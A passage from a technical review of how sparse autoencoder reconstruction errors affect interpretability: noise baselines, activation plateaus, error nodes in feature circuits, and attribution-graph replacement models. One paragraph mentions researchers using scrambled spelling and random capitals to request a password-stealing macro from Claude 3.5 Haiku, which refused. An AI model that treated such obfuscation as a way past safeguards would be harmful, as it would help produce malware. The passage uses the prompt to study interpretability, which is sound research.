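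A small drop in performance when the reconstruction is spliced in is also weak evidence that the features are meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen at random values. The frozen versions were only modestly worse on loss and KL. A version that allowed small adjustments to random decoder directions closely matched fully trained ReLU SAEs, and sometimes beat them. In the extreme case, a dictionary made of the neurons themselves reconstructs every activation perfectly without explaining any of them.

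For a causal experiment, the most useful figures are the KL divergence and the raw increase in loss, in nats, from inserting the reconstruction, reported with the layer, token positions and kind of text. Readers can calculate the loss recovered if they also have the original loss and the loss with the activations set to zero.

### Comparing the error with random noise

None of these measures shows whether a reconstruction does more damage than we would expect given its distance from the original. Gao and colleagues found that, at the same sparsity and squared error, TopK SAEs raised GPT-2's loss less than other designs did, which suggests that the damage doesn't depend on distance alone.

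The claim that reconstruction errors are systematically harmful goes back to an experiment by Wes Gurnee in March 2024. Gurnee ran Bloom's residual-stream SAEs for GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens, in 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens. For each activation x, he measured the distance to its reconstruction, ε = ‖x − x̂‖. He then replaced x with a random point at distance ε from x, and compared the resulting KL divergence with the KL divergence from replacing x with x̂.

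The reconstruction did much more damage than the random point. Its KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large, depending on the layer, and the rise in loss was about 2 to 4 times as large. For SAEs trained on the output of attention heads, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee expected a smaller gap there, because replacing one layer's attention output leaves the rest of the residual stream intact. He called the errors "pathological", a term others adopted.

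Shrinkage was an obvious possible explanation for the gap, since it makes a reconstruction shorter than the original activation. Controlling for length did not remove the gap in the residual stream, though length explained more of it in the attention SAEs. Because the control adjusts the length of the whole vector, it can't rule out uneven shrinkage, in which some features lose more of their strength than others.

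Another possibility was that errors at neighboring tokens resemble each other and add up, whereas independent random noise partly cancels. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation at token 32 alone and tracked the predictions for the next 16 tokens. The overall damage was smaller, but the reconstruction's KL was still more than twice the random point's at token 32. The same was true at token 33 in every layer except the last.

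The gap varies widely from token to token. For single tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the reconstruction's KL with the KLs of 500 random points at the same distance. Some reconstructions had about the same KL as a typical random point, and many had a far higher one. The whole distribution of KL values was shifted upward, so a few outliers can't explain the average gap. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have one at other layers too, but the size of the gap didn't correlate with how common the token was.

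### Activation plateaus

The argument against Gurnee's baseline starts with how networks respond to noise. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small and rotated them in random directions while keeping their length fixed. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, then rose quickly. They call the flat region an activation plateau, and they didn't find one for artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution.

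They suggest that error correction explains this. A network that computes with features in superposition has to suppress the interference between them. Small random noise looks like interference, so the network suppresses the noise too.

Some of the plateau may come from using KL as the measure. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that KL follows a step-shaped curve even when the noise is added at the end of the network, where no layers are left to correct it. They switched to measuring how far the final layer's activation moves. On that measure, the curve slopes gently upward before the jump instead of staying flat, but the jump is still there.

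*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found regions in OLMo-7B similar to those in GPT-2. The boundaries in OLMo-7B became sharper during training, and untrained networks had no such regions.

So Gurnee's random points may do little damage because the network is robust to that kind of noise. If so, it is unclear whether reconstruction error should be compared with it.

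### Building a fairer baseline

The noise in Gurnee's test is isotropic, meaning it is equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and later layers are probably most sensitive to changes along the directions where activations vary a lot.

A second-order approximation makes the effect of this clear. KL divergence is zero at the original activation and can't be negative, so it has no first-order term. For a small displacement e,

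KL ≈ ½ eᵀGe

where G is a matrix describing how sensitive the output distribution is to each direction. Isotropic noise of length ε gives an average of ½ε² tr(G)/d in d dimensions, which is the sensitivity averaged over every direction. Suppose GPT-2's output depends equally on 100 of the activation's 768 dimensions and not at all on the others. Isotropic noise puts 13% of its squared length into the 100 that matter. An error with 40% of its squared length there would produce about three times the KL, inside the range Gurnee found, without being unusual for a vector made from real activations.

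Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, built a baseline to account for this. Heimersheim and Mendel had already tried random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, but had moved from the original activation toward the random one. That direction, x_random − x, includes −x, so part of the change consists of removing the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that this alone increases the KL. Their new directions leave the original out:

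- Covariance-matched mixture: d = r₁ − r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are random draws from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations.
- Real mixture: d = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are activations from two other tokens.

To repeat Gurnee's test, they moved each activation a distance ε along one of these directions. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is also a sum of features, some with negative strengths.

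On about 2 million tokens, Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that reconstructions do far more damage than isotropic noise. Most of the excess disappeared when they used the new baselines instead. At layer 6, reconstructions from SAEs with different numbers of active features produced nearly the same average KL as the covariance-matched mixture. The match varied considerably at other layers, and Daniel Lee's forum write-up (2024) leaves the reason as an open question. The paper concludes that the errors are no longer pathologically high, which is well supported at layer 6 but less so for GPT-2 as a whole.

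The correction also cast doubt on an earlier result from Heimersheim and Mendel, who had reported that moving toward a real activation ends the plateau sooner than moving toward a covariance-matched random one. The difference nearly disappeared when the original activation was left out of both directions, and Heimersheim has since said he is less confident in the finding.

The new baseline may be slightly too gentle. A reconstruction error e usually contains part of the original activation x, so deleting it tends to move the activation partly against x. If the reconstruction x̂ is a least-squares fit, so that x̂ and e are perpendicular, deleting an error with 20% of the activation's squared length moves the activation in a direction whose cosine with x is −0.45. A difference between two unrelated activations has no tendency to point against x. A stricter test would match this cosine as well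 as the covariance.

### Errors along feature directions

A comment on Gurnee's post proposed an explanation of the gap that is more favorable to the dictionary. If the later layers read features as projections onto particular directions, adding a small random vector changes all the projections a little, and error correction removes the change. A dictionary that has learned the right directions but slightly wrong strengths concentrates its errors on a few features, and error correction does not remove them. On this account, a large KL is a sign that the dictionary found the directions the network uses.

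Gurnee replied that, if so, reconstructions should nearly always do more damage than random points, but for many tokens they didn't. Other commenters suggested that the SAEs were missing some features, which would also make the error more harmful than noise. The excess KL doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It would help to know how much of the error a linear function of the activation can predict.

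Later experiments partly support the favorable reading. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along individual SAE features that weren't active in the text. Every set of features they tested had more effect than isotropic noise, but only some had more effect than the covariance-matched mixture. Features from sparser dictionaries had the largest effect.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested the idea on larger networks. They rotated activations at layer 2 along a candidate feature direction, along a second one, and along mixtures of the two, and recorded how far they had to go before the plateau ended. They then modeled the network's response as depending on

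Σᵢ wᵢ |fᵢ·v|^p

where v is the displacement, the fᵢ are the candidate directions and the wᵢ are weights. At p = 2, a mixture ends the plateau as easily as a pure direction. Above 2, the network is more sensitive to pure directions.

In Gemma 2 9B, p averaged 2.42 for directions built from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and 2.28 for 33 frequently active SAE features. It was 2.03 for random directions and 2.05 for averaged differences between unrelated activations. The result for prompt pairs held in six networks with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, but the SAE features were tested only in Gemma.

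The effect is real but small. With p = 2.28 in their formula, an even mixture of two equally sensitive features needs only about a 4% larger displacement than either feature alone. A difference that small is unlikely to produce a KL ratio of 4.5. The experiment also used chosen directions instead of actual reconstruction errors, so the evidence for Gurnee's ratios still comes from GPT-2 small.

Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 responds to vectors made of SAE features as it does to real activations. They started from a real activation at layer 1, moved toward a target in steps of 0.5, and recorded the step at which the final layer's activation changed fastest. An earlier step means the network is more sensitive to the target.

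| Target | Average step of fastest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 |
| SAE reconstruction of a real activation | 41.5 |
| Features chosen to match frequency and the angles between features | 43.5 |
| Features chosen to match frequency only | 49.6 |
| Random vector with matching mean and covariance | 52.5 |

Reconstructions behaved almost exactly like real activations and also had plateaus around them, but arbitrary combinations of features did not, even when each feature was replaced by one that fires about as often. This is reassuring about unedited reconstructions but less so about edited ones, because patching creates feature combinations the network may never have produced. The original activation-target comparison also has the flaw that Lee and Heimersheim identified, because every direction in it contains −x. The contrasts between targets are therefore safer evidence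 than the individual numbers.

A reconstruction can look like a natural activation and still lack information that the original carried. For example, the reconstruction of "The teacher" could lose the information that the noun is singular.

### What each baseline answers

The dispute is partly about which question to ask, and the baselines answer different ones.

| What the spliced run is compared with | Question it answers |
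|---|---|
| The original activation | How much does splicing change the network's output? |
| The activation set to zero | How much better is the reconstruction than no activation at all? |
| Isotropic noise at the same distance | Does the error lie in directions that matter more than average? |
| Mixtures of other activations at the same distance | Is the error more harmful than a typical activation-like change of that size? |

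Only the first comparison measures the bias in a patching experiment. If splicing and a real mixture at the same distance each cause a KL divergence of 0.3 nats, the error isn't pathological by Lee and Heimersheim's standard, but splicing has still shifted the network's predictions by 0.3 nats before the experimenter changes any feature. An error might also do four times as much damage as isotropic noise and still be harmless in practice, if the noise does almost none.

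The noise baselines are more useful for deciding how to improve a dictionary. If an error is much more harmful than a mixture of the same length, the dictionary is losing something the network particularly depends on, and a training objective that takes account of the output might recover it. If the two are equally harmful, making the error smaller is more promising.

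## Keeping the error as a node in a feature circuit

Replacing a network's activations with a dictionary's reconstructions leaves out the reconstruction error, which can change the network's output. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping the error term in the network and measuring its effect alongside the features' effects. Marks and colleagues did this to build sparse feature circuits, which are small graphs of features and error terms, each meant to account for one behavior of a network.

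### From activations to a graph

The method needs a dictionary at each place where the researcher wants to look. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues used 19: one for the token embeddings, and one each for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of the six layers. During a run, they write each activation as its features plus the offset b and the error term e. This leaves the network's output unchanged, but each strength fᵢ and each error e is now a separate variable that the researcher can patch, ablate or differentiate. Each of these variables is a node. The rest of the method has five steps:

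1. Run the network on the clean and patch inputs, and record every node's value and the output measure m.
2. Estimate each node's indirect effect on m, and average it over many pairs of inputs.
3. Keep the nodes whose average effect is larger than a threshold, whether positive or negative.
4. Estimate the effect of each connection between two nodes while holding the nodes between them fixed, and keep the connections above a second threshold.
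5. Ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behavior remains.

When all the sentences follow one template, the method treats a feature as a separate node at each token position. On ordinary text, it adds up the feature's effects over all positions, so the feature is a single node.

### Estimating the effects

Measuring an indirect effect exactly takes a separate run for each node, and the 19 dictionaries have more than 600,000 features per token position. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of m at the clean input:

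IE ≈ ∇ₐm |ₐ₌ₐ_clean · (a_patch − a_clean)

These estimates take two forward passes and one backward pass. If g is the gradient of m with respect to the whole activation x, the gradient for a feature's strength is g·vᵢ and the gradient for the error is g. The estimates at one place and token position therefore add up exactly to the estimated effect of patching the whole activation. The error node's share is g·(e_p − e_c), the same shortfall that arises when an experimenter patches only the features.

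A gradient at one point can be a poor guide to a large change. Suppose m = max(0, a − 1), and a patch moves a from 0.5 to 2. The true effect is 1, but the gradient at 0.5 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient over N points between the two values:

IE ≈ (1/N) Σ_α ∇ₐm |_(α·a_clean + (1−α)·a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean), with α = 0, 1/N, …, (N−1)/N

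With N = 10, the value Marks and colleagues used, seven of the ten points in this example have a gradient of 1, so the estimate is 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, close to the true effect. This method takes more computation because each point needs its own backward pass, and nodes that depend on one another need separate calculations.

Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact effects on 30 sentences. Attribution patching was accurate for most features and error terms, but it underestimated effects in the first layer's MLP and in the residual stream of the early layers. These nodes have the most nonlinear computation after them, which probably explains the underestimates. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there, so they used it for their circuits.

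The failure can be far worse in larger networks. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) patched whole MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on 100 pairs of prompts and found a correlation of only 0.006 between attribution patching and the true effects. Their method, relevance patching, reached 0.956. It also needs only one backward pass, but it treats attention weights, normalization factors and part of each activation function as constants when it computes the gradient.

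### Testing the circuit

The test sets every node outside the circuit C to its average value at that token position. Faithfulness is the share of the network's performance that remains:

Faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m(M) is the average output measure in the full network, and m(∅) is its average when every node is ablated. For example, if the full network scores 4, the fully ablated one 0 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is 0.75. Completeness is the same ratio computed for everything outside the circuit. It should be close to zero, because removing a complete circuit should remove the behavior.

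Ablating an error node to its average keeps whatever the errors have in common across the test sentences and removes only what varies between them, whereas splicing deletes the whole error. The choice of ablation can change how faithful a circuit appears. In a forum post on circuit metrics, Niels and Iván give the example of a group of components whose combined output is the same on every input. Leaving the group out of the circuit greatly reduces faithfulness if the ablation sets its output to zero, but not if the ablation uses its output from another input.

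Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because early nodes tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words from those used to find the circuit. This is reasonable, but it means the reported faithfulness doesn't cover the early layers, where the gradient estimates are also least reliable.

### Results on subject-verb agreement

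The test sentences came in four types, from simple ones such as "The parents" to ones with a clause between the subject and its verb, such as "The athlete that the managers like". Each pair of inputs differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. In the 2024 version, Marks and colleagues studied only Pythia-70M and reported that fewer than 100 nodes were needed for most of the performance. The 2025 conference version added Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope dictionaries.

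| | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Features and error nodes needed for most of the performance | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons needed for half of the performance | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Circuit that the researchers interpreted | 86 nodes | 223 nodes |
| Faithfulness of that circuit | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The interpreted circuits cover one sentence type, agreement across a relative clause. Marks and colleagues chose the threshold to keep the number of nodes manageable while holding faithfulness above 0.2. In both networks, they found two routes to the verb. In the first route, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb forms. In the second, features that detect the clause's boundaries help carry this information to the end of the clause. This description is plausible, but the circuits behind it retain only about a fifth of the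 performance.

Removing the residual-stream error nodes from the circuits severely reduced performance, and adding more features could not restore it. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes reduced performance less. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia-70M, choosing nodes by relevance patching, and found the same pattern.

The increases in loss from splicing in the Pythia dictionaries follow the same order. Inserting a single residual-stream reconstruction raised the loss by 0.24 to 0.58 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct token by 21% to 44%. An MLP reconstruction raised the loss by 0.06 to 0.15 nats, and an attention reconstruction raised it by 0.01 to 0.05.

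### What an error node can hide

Counting an error term as one node makes a circuit look smaller than it is. In Pythia-70M, each error node is a vector of 512 numbers, so three of them contain 1,536 numbers, slightly more than the 1,500 neurons in the comparison. In Gemma 2 2B, 22 residual-stream errors contain as many numbers as the 50,000 neurons. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, so they also report circuits without error nodes.

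The threshold can also favor error nodes over features. Suppose a dictionary lacks 100 features that would each have an effect of 0.01. At a threshold of 0.1, none of them would enter the circuit separately, but an error term that combines them has an effect of 1 and would enter. However, if an error contains two parts with effects of +1 and −1, its total effect is zero and the method drops it, even though either part would pass the threshold on its own.

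The more basic objection is that an error node can carry any computation the dictionary failed to capture, so a circuit can be highly faithful because of components that nobody has interpreted. Marks and colleagues could label error nodes only by guessing what they do from their position in the graph or the features around them.

Human raters found the features easier to understand than neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave the most important features for agreement across a relative clause an average interpretability of 62, compared with 30 for the corresponding neurons. But some features in these circuits, like the error nodes, remain uninterpreted. The Gemma dictionaries contain features that fire mainly on the marker at the start of a text. These can have large effects on the output, but Marks and colleagues could not interpret them and left them out of their annotations.

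Even so, an explicit error node is better than leaving the error out of the graph, because a reader can see where the explanation is missing and estimate how much is missing. The same idea is behind the error nodes in transcoder graphs. It might also provide a way to grade dictionaries. In their 2024 version, Marks and colleagues noticed that circuits built with better SAEs attributed a smaller share of the total effect to error nodes. One possible score is

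error share = Σ|IE(error nodes)| / Σ|IE(all nodes)|

Unlike FVU, this score measures how important the error is for a particular task. It would have to include the nodes below the threshold, or it would depend on where the researcher set that threshold. It would also understate errors whose parts have effects that cancel, because a dictionary that separated those parts would count each effect at its full size.

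### Does the behavior depend on the features?

The completeness test partly addresses the objection that the error nodes might produce the behavior on their own. Marks and colleagues found that ablating only a few nodes from a feature circuit eliminated the network's performance on the task, even when they left every error term in place, so the error terms could not produce the behavior without those features. To get the same result with neurons, they had to ablate hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

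A simple model shows what we can conclude from this result. Let f represent the circuit's features and e its error terms, with each variable equal to 1 normally and 0 when ablated. The output is 1 in the full network, and the table gives the output after each ablation.

| What the output depends on | Errors ablated, features kept | Features ablated, errors kept |
|---|---|---|
| Features only: f | 1 | 0 |
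| Errors only: e | 0 | 1 |
| Both together: f × e | 0 | 0 |
| Either one: max(f, e) | 1 | 1 |

The completeness result rules out the second and fourth rows, but distinguishing the first from the third requires the faithfulness test with the errors ablated. For the residual stream, the results look most like the third row, since performance drops sharply when either the features or the errors are missing. For the attention and MLP errors, the results are closer to the first row.

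A large drop after ablating the errors still does not prove that they carry information about the subject. Niels and Iván describe a network in which one component does the whole task while two others output +1 and −1, which cancel. Removing one of the pair ruins the output, even though neither is needed. A feature and an error term could cancel in the same way if the dictionary overestimates the feature's strength and the error corrects it. Mean ablation preserves a constant correction but not one that varies from sentence to sentence.

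The AI Safety Camp experiment described earlier is better evidence that the errors for Gemma 2 2B carry grammatical number, because cancellation alone would not obviously move the output toward the other verb form.

The completeness test is also limited when the circuit spans several layers. The researcher does not overwrite the errors, but the network still recomputes every activation after an ablated feature, so the later errors change too. Information could therefore pass from an early feature into a later error term and then to the output. Ablating the early feature would eliminate the behavior even if the later steps ran entirely through errors.

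*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses sparse regression to find feature circuits for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. When it ablates features in the original network, its circuits score about as well as those from the method of Marks and colleagues. To test individual connections, it sets coefficients to zero in a linear model that predicts the output from features. This second test measures a connection's role in the linear model rather than in the original network, so it can't show what the SAE errors contribute in the network.

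### Comparison with neuron circuits

Neurons have no reconstruction error, so the case for accepting error nodes depends partly on how much smaller feature circuits are than neuron circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. An MLP computes a wide layer of hidden activations, each with its own nonlinearity, and then mixes them into a shorter output vector. Earlier work treated the entries of the output vector as neurons, whereas Arora and colleagues used the hidden activations.

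They tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same agreement benchmark, using 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 to test it. With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Relevance patching eliminated the remaining difference in size. About 200 hidden neurons then gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness without an error term. The SAE circuits had an advantage because they could include error nodes.

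Hidden neurons also performed similarly to SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the 2B model, increasing the dictionary from about 16,000 to 65,000 features did not make the feature circuits much smaller. These results weaken the claim that feature circuits are far more compact than neuron circuits, at least for agreement. But Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Each of their circuits also covers only one kind of component, so even when a circuit of MLP neurons scores near-perfectly, attention can still carry information outside it.

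The choice of attribution method also affects which components a circuit contains. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared relevance patching with a version of integrated gradients on six tasks and five models. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs, overlap was the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between circuits that integrated gradients found for different tasks.

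Li and Subramani also tested whether a circuit is specific to its task. For circuits of heads and MLPs found with integrated gradients, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but they varied so much between examples that neurons shared by at least half the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Preliminary results suggest that feature circuits aren't both specific and consistent either.

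Faithfulness and completeness are both measured on a single task, so neither can show whether a circuit's nodes are specific to that task. This is a particular concern for error nodes, because every activation has an error term whatever the task, while most features are inactive on any given input. Ablating the error nodes from one task's circuit while the network performs an unrelated task would show whether their effect is specific to the first task.

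## Error nodes in attribution graphs and replacement models

Methods that build circuits from SAE features keep the reconstruction error as a node and estimate each connection from gradients. Anthropic's circuit tracing method, which Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025, instead builds a copy of the network in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLPs. The method adjusts this copy so that its connections can be calculated exactly on one prompt, and the reconstruction errors become nodes in the resulting graph. The copy's output on that prompt is identical to the original network's, but this is not evidence that the two compute the output in the same way.

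### The full replacement model

In symbols, a CLT's prediction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

Here a_k lists the strengths of the features that read the residual stream at layer k, and D_{k→ℓ} holds the directions they write at layer ℓ. The error term is e_ℓ = y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ, where y_ℓ is the MLP's true output.

The full replacement model replaces y_ℓ with ŷ_ℓ at every layer and computes attention as usual. This is splicing at every layer at once, so the errors compound from layer to layer.

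Ameisen and colleagues compared the most likely next token in the original network and the replacement model. Their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and with it the tokens matched on 50% of test prompts. To exclude trivially easy tokens, they used random snippets of text where the original network predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Every mismatch is therefore a correct prediction that the replacement model lost, although agreement on unfiltered text would probably be higher. Larger CLTs matched more often, and CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders, which model each MLP separately.

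Replacing every layer is also hard in image models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image encoder stayed close to its normal performance when transcoders replaced only its last MLPs, but performance fell when they replaced the MLPs at all layers and token positions. CLTs and per-layer transcoders behaved very similarly in that test.

A graph of the full replacement model would need no error nodes, but on half of the language prompts it would explain a prediction the original network does not make.

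### Why the local version always matches

To get around this, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate copy for each prompt, called a local replacement model:

1. Run the original network on the prompt. Record its attention patterns, its normalization denominators (the numbers that rescale the residual stream) and the CLT's error at every layer and token position.
2. Replace the MLPs with the CLT.
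3. Use the recorded attention patterns and denominators instead of computing new ones.
4. Add each recorded error to the CLT's output as a constant.

This model reproduces every activation of the original on that prompt, and a short argument shows why. Both models start from the same token embeddings. If their residual streams agree up to layer ℓ, the CLT computes the same ŷ_ℓ as in step 1, and the output at that layer is

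ŷ_ℓ + e_ℓ = ŷ_ℓ + (y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ) = y_ℓ

The residual streams then agree at the next layer too, and so on through the last layer. This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the CLT. A CLT with random features would also give an exact match, as would one with no features, whose error term would be the entire MLP output.

For example, an MLP that squares a single number outputs 4 at x = 2. A useless dictionary that predicts −x gives −2, so the recorded error is 6 and the corrected output is −2 + 6 = 4, matching the original. If x increases to 3 and the error stays fixed, the original output rises to 9, but the replacement's falls to −3 + 6 = 3.

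Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and diverges further away. The comparison is too favorable to the replacement model, because a first-order Taylor approximation matches both the function's value and its slope at that point, while adding a constant error guarantees only that the value matches. They use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the replacement model's response to a perturbation matches the original model's, which has to be tested separately.

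### From the local model to a graph

With attention and normalization frozen, the only nonlinear steps left in the local model are the thresholds that decide whether each feature is active. The researcher can then draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

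where a_s is the strength of s. The factor w_{s→t} adds up every direct route from the directions that s writes to the direction that t reads, through the residual stream and the frozen attention. For an error node, the error vector takes the place of the feature's contribution. One backward pass gives all the incoming edges of a node. Given the frozen quantities, these weights are exact.

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The error depends on everything earlier in the original network's computation, but in the graph it is a fixed input, so a researcher who traces a path back to an error node can't go any further.

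Freezing attention hides causes without producing an error node. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, which Claude 3.5 Haiku answers correctly with "B". The graph traces the answer to features that respond to tokens following "(B)". It doesn't show how the model picked out 1945, because that step determines which tokens the model attends to, and the attention pattern is held fixed in the graph. They found many prompts where this made the graph essentially useless.

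### The replacement and completeness scores

Two scores summarize how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both start from the absolute values of the edges, scaled so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. If A_ts is the share of node t's input that comes from node s, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The entry B_ts is the sum of the strengths of all paths from s to t, where a path's strength is the product of the shares along it. When t is the output, B_ts is the influence of s on the output.

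- The replacement score is the total influence of the prompt's tokens on the output. Every path traced back from the output ends at a token or an error node, so the influences of tokens and error nodes add up to 1.
- The completeness score is Σₜ Iₜ(1 − Eₜ) / Σₜ Iₜ, summed over the nodes that have inputs. Eₜ is the share of node t's input that comes from error nodes, and Iₜ is the influence of t on the output, counted as 1 for the output itself.

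A graph with four edges shows the difference.

| Edge | Share of the receiving node's input |
|---|---|
| Feature to output | 0.8 |
| Error node to output | 0.2 |
| Token to feature | 0.5 |
| Earlier error node to feature | 0.5 |

Only one path leads from the token to the output, and its strength is 0.5 × 0.8, so the replacement score is 0.4. The completeness score is a weighted average of the fraction of each node's input that comes from sources other than errors. This fraction is 0.8 for the output, which has a weight of 1, and 0.5 for the feature, which has a weight of 0.8, so the score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8, or 0.67. Completeness includes the explained part of each step, while the replacement score includes only paths that run from the prompt to the output.

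Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone".

| Dictionary (10 million features) | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 |

These figures come from one prompt, but averages over the evaluation prompts also favored CLTs. The completeness scores are almost equal, so both graphs explain the typical step about equally well. The gap in replacement scores probably comes mostly from the number of steps. On a different prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If each step keeps 80% of the influence with the CLT and 78% with per-layer transcoders, paths of these lengths keep 60% and 40%, which is close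 to the published scores.

Whether a shorter path is an improvement depends on what the network does. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT graph merges them into features at layer 1, which makes it easier to read. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforce one another, and the CLT graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original network works that way too, the CLT's account is less faithful despite its higher score.

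Because the scores use absolute values, a low score doesn't prove that errors drive the output. Suppose a feature receives +1 from a token, +5 from one error node and −5 from another. The errors cancel, so the token supplies the whole net input, but the errors make up 10/11 of the total absolute input.

The scores also depend on how much of the graph remains. Researchers usually prune weak nodes before reading a graph, and the pruned nodes then count as errors. For one acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 (the default pruning) and 0.58 with 27. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionaries, scores the subgraph a user has built and counts a feature as explained only if the user has put it into a group.

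*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classes the replacement score, despite its name, as a measure of reconstruction, along with FVU. To measure how well the dictionary can replace the MLPs, the paper uses the KL divergence and top-token accuracy of the full replacement model, on the grounds that this model should be able to explain the network's behavior on its own.

### A refusal with a hidden origin

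Error nodes can dominate a graph when the prompt is unlike the CLT's training text. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling and random capitals to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for an office macro that steals passwords, and the model refused. The graph contains refusal-related features at the start of the model's reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what activated those features. The word "passwords", the meaning of the whole request, or the strange spelling might have triggered the refusal.

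This graph is evidence only that the CLT had no features for the request. The network itself may still have represented it clearly. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who describe an open-source library for building these graphs in *circuit-tracer*, similarly warn that a graph may omit important mechanisms when a large share of the influence starts at error nodes.

### Do the two models respond alike?

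Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the graphs predict what happens in the original network. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the relative change in each later feature. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is good evidence that the graphs identify which pairs of features interact strongly. It does not show whether one feature excites or inhibits the other, because influence has no sign and the comparison used absolute values.

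Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, built graphs of conversations from SAE features in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. For the 40 strongest edges in each graph, they shifted the activation along the source feature's direction and measured the change in the target. Across 300 conversations and three types of SAE, the edge and the measured effect had the same sign almost 100% of the time, and at least 95% of the time in every graph. The correlation between their sizes fell as conversations got longer, probably because the edges leave out higher-order effects that build up over more text.

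A more demanding test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models at a single token position, with attention frozen in both, and measured how each model's activations changed from its clean run at every later layer. One layer after the perturbation, the two change vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. These values are consistent with vectors of equal length, since a cosine of 0.8 would put them 37 degrees apart and make the squared distance between them 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times their squared length. The replacement model's response at this layer is therefore about the right size but somewhat off in direction.

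The discrepancies compound over later layers. The direction gradually becomes less accurate, and the size can be badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalization causes the errors in size. Normalization in the original network damps a perturbation that lengthens the residual stream, but the local model lacks this damping because it keeps the old normalization denominators.

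The constant errors are another source of disagreement. If δ is a perturbation to the input of one MLP, the difference between the original output and the local model's output is

y(x + δ) − [ŷ(x + δ) + e(x)] = e(x + δ) − e(x)

The replacement model holds the error term constant, so its response to a perturbation differs from the original model's only if the perturbation changes the error. The perturbation test therefore measures how far the assumption of constant error fails. A large error that stays the same would not make the responses differ, but a small one that changes quickly would.

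This may partly explain why larger dictionaries didn't help. They reconstruct activations better, but their responses were no more accurate in direction, and those of the largest dictionaries were slightly less accurate. Errors in magnitude were worse. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities. Lower reconstruction error is therefore not enough reason to trust a graph's causal predictions.

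### Constrained and iterative patching

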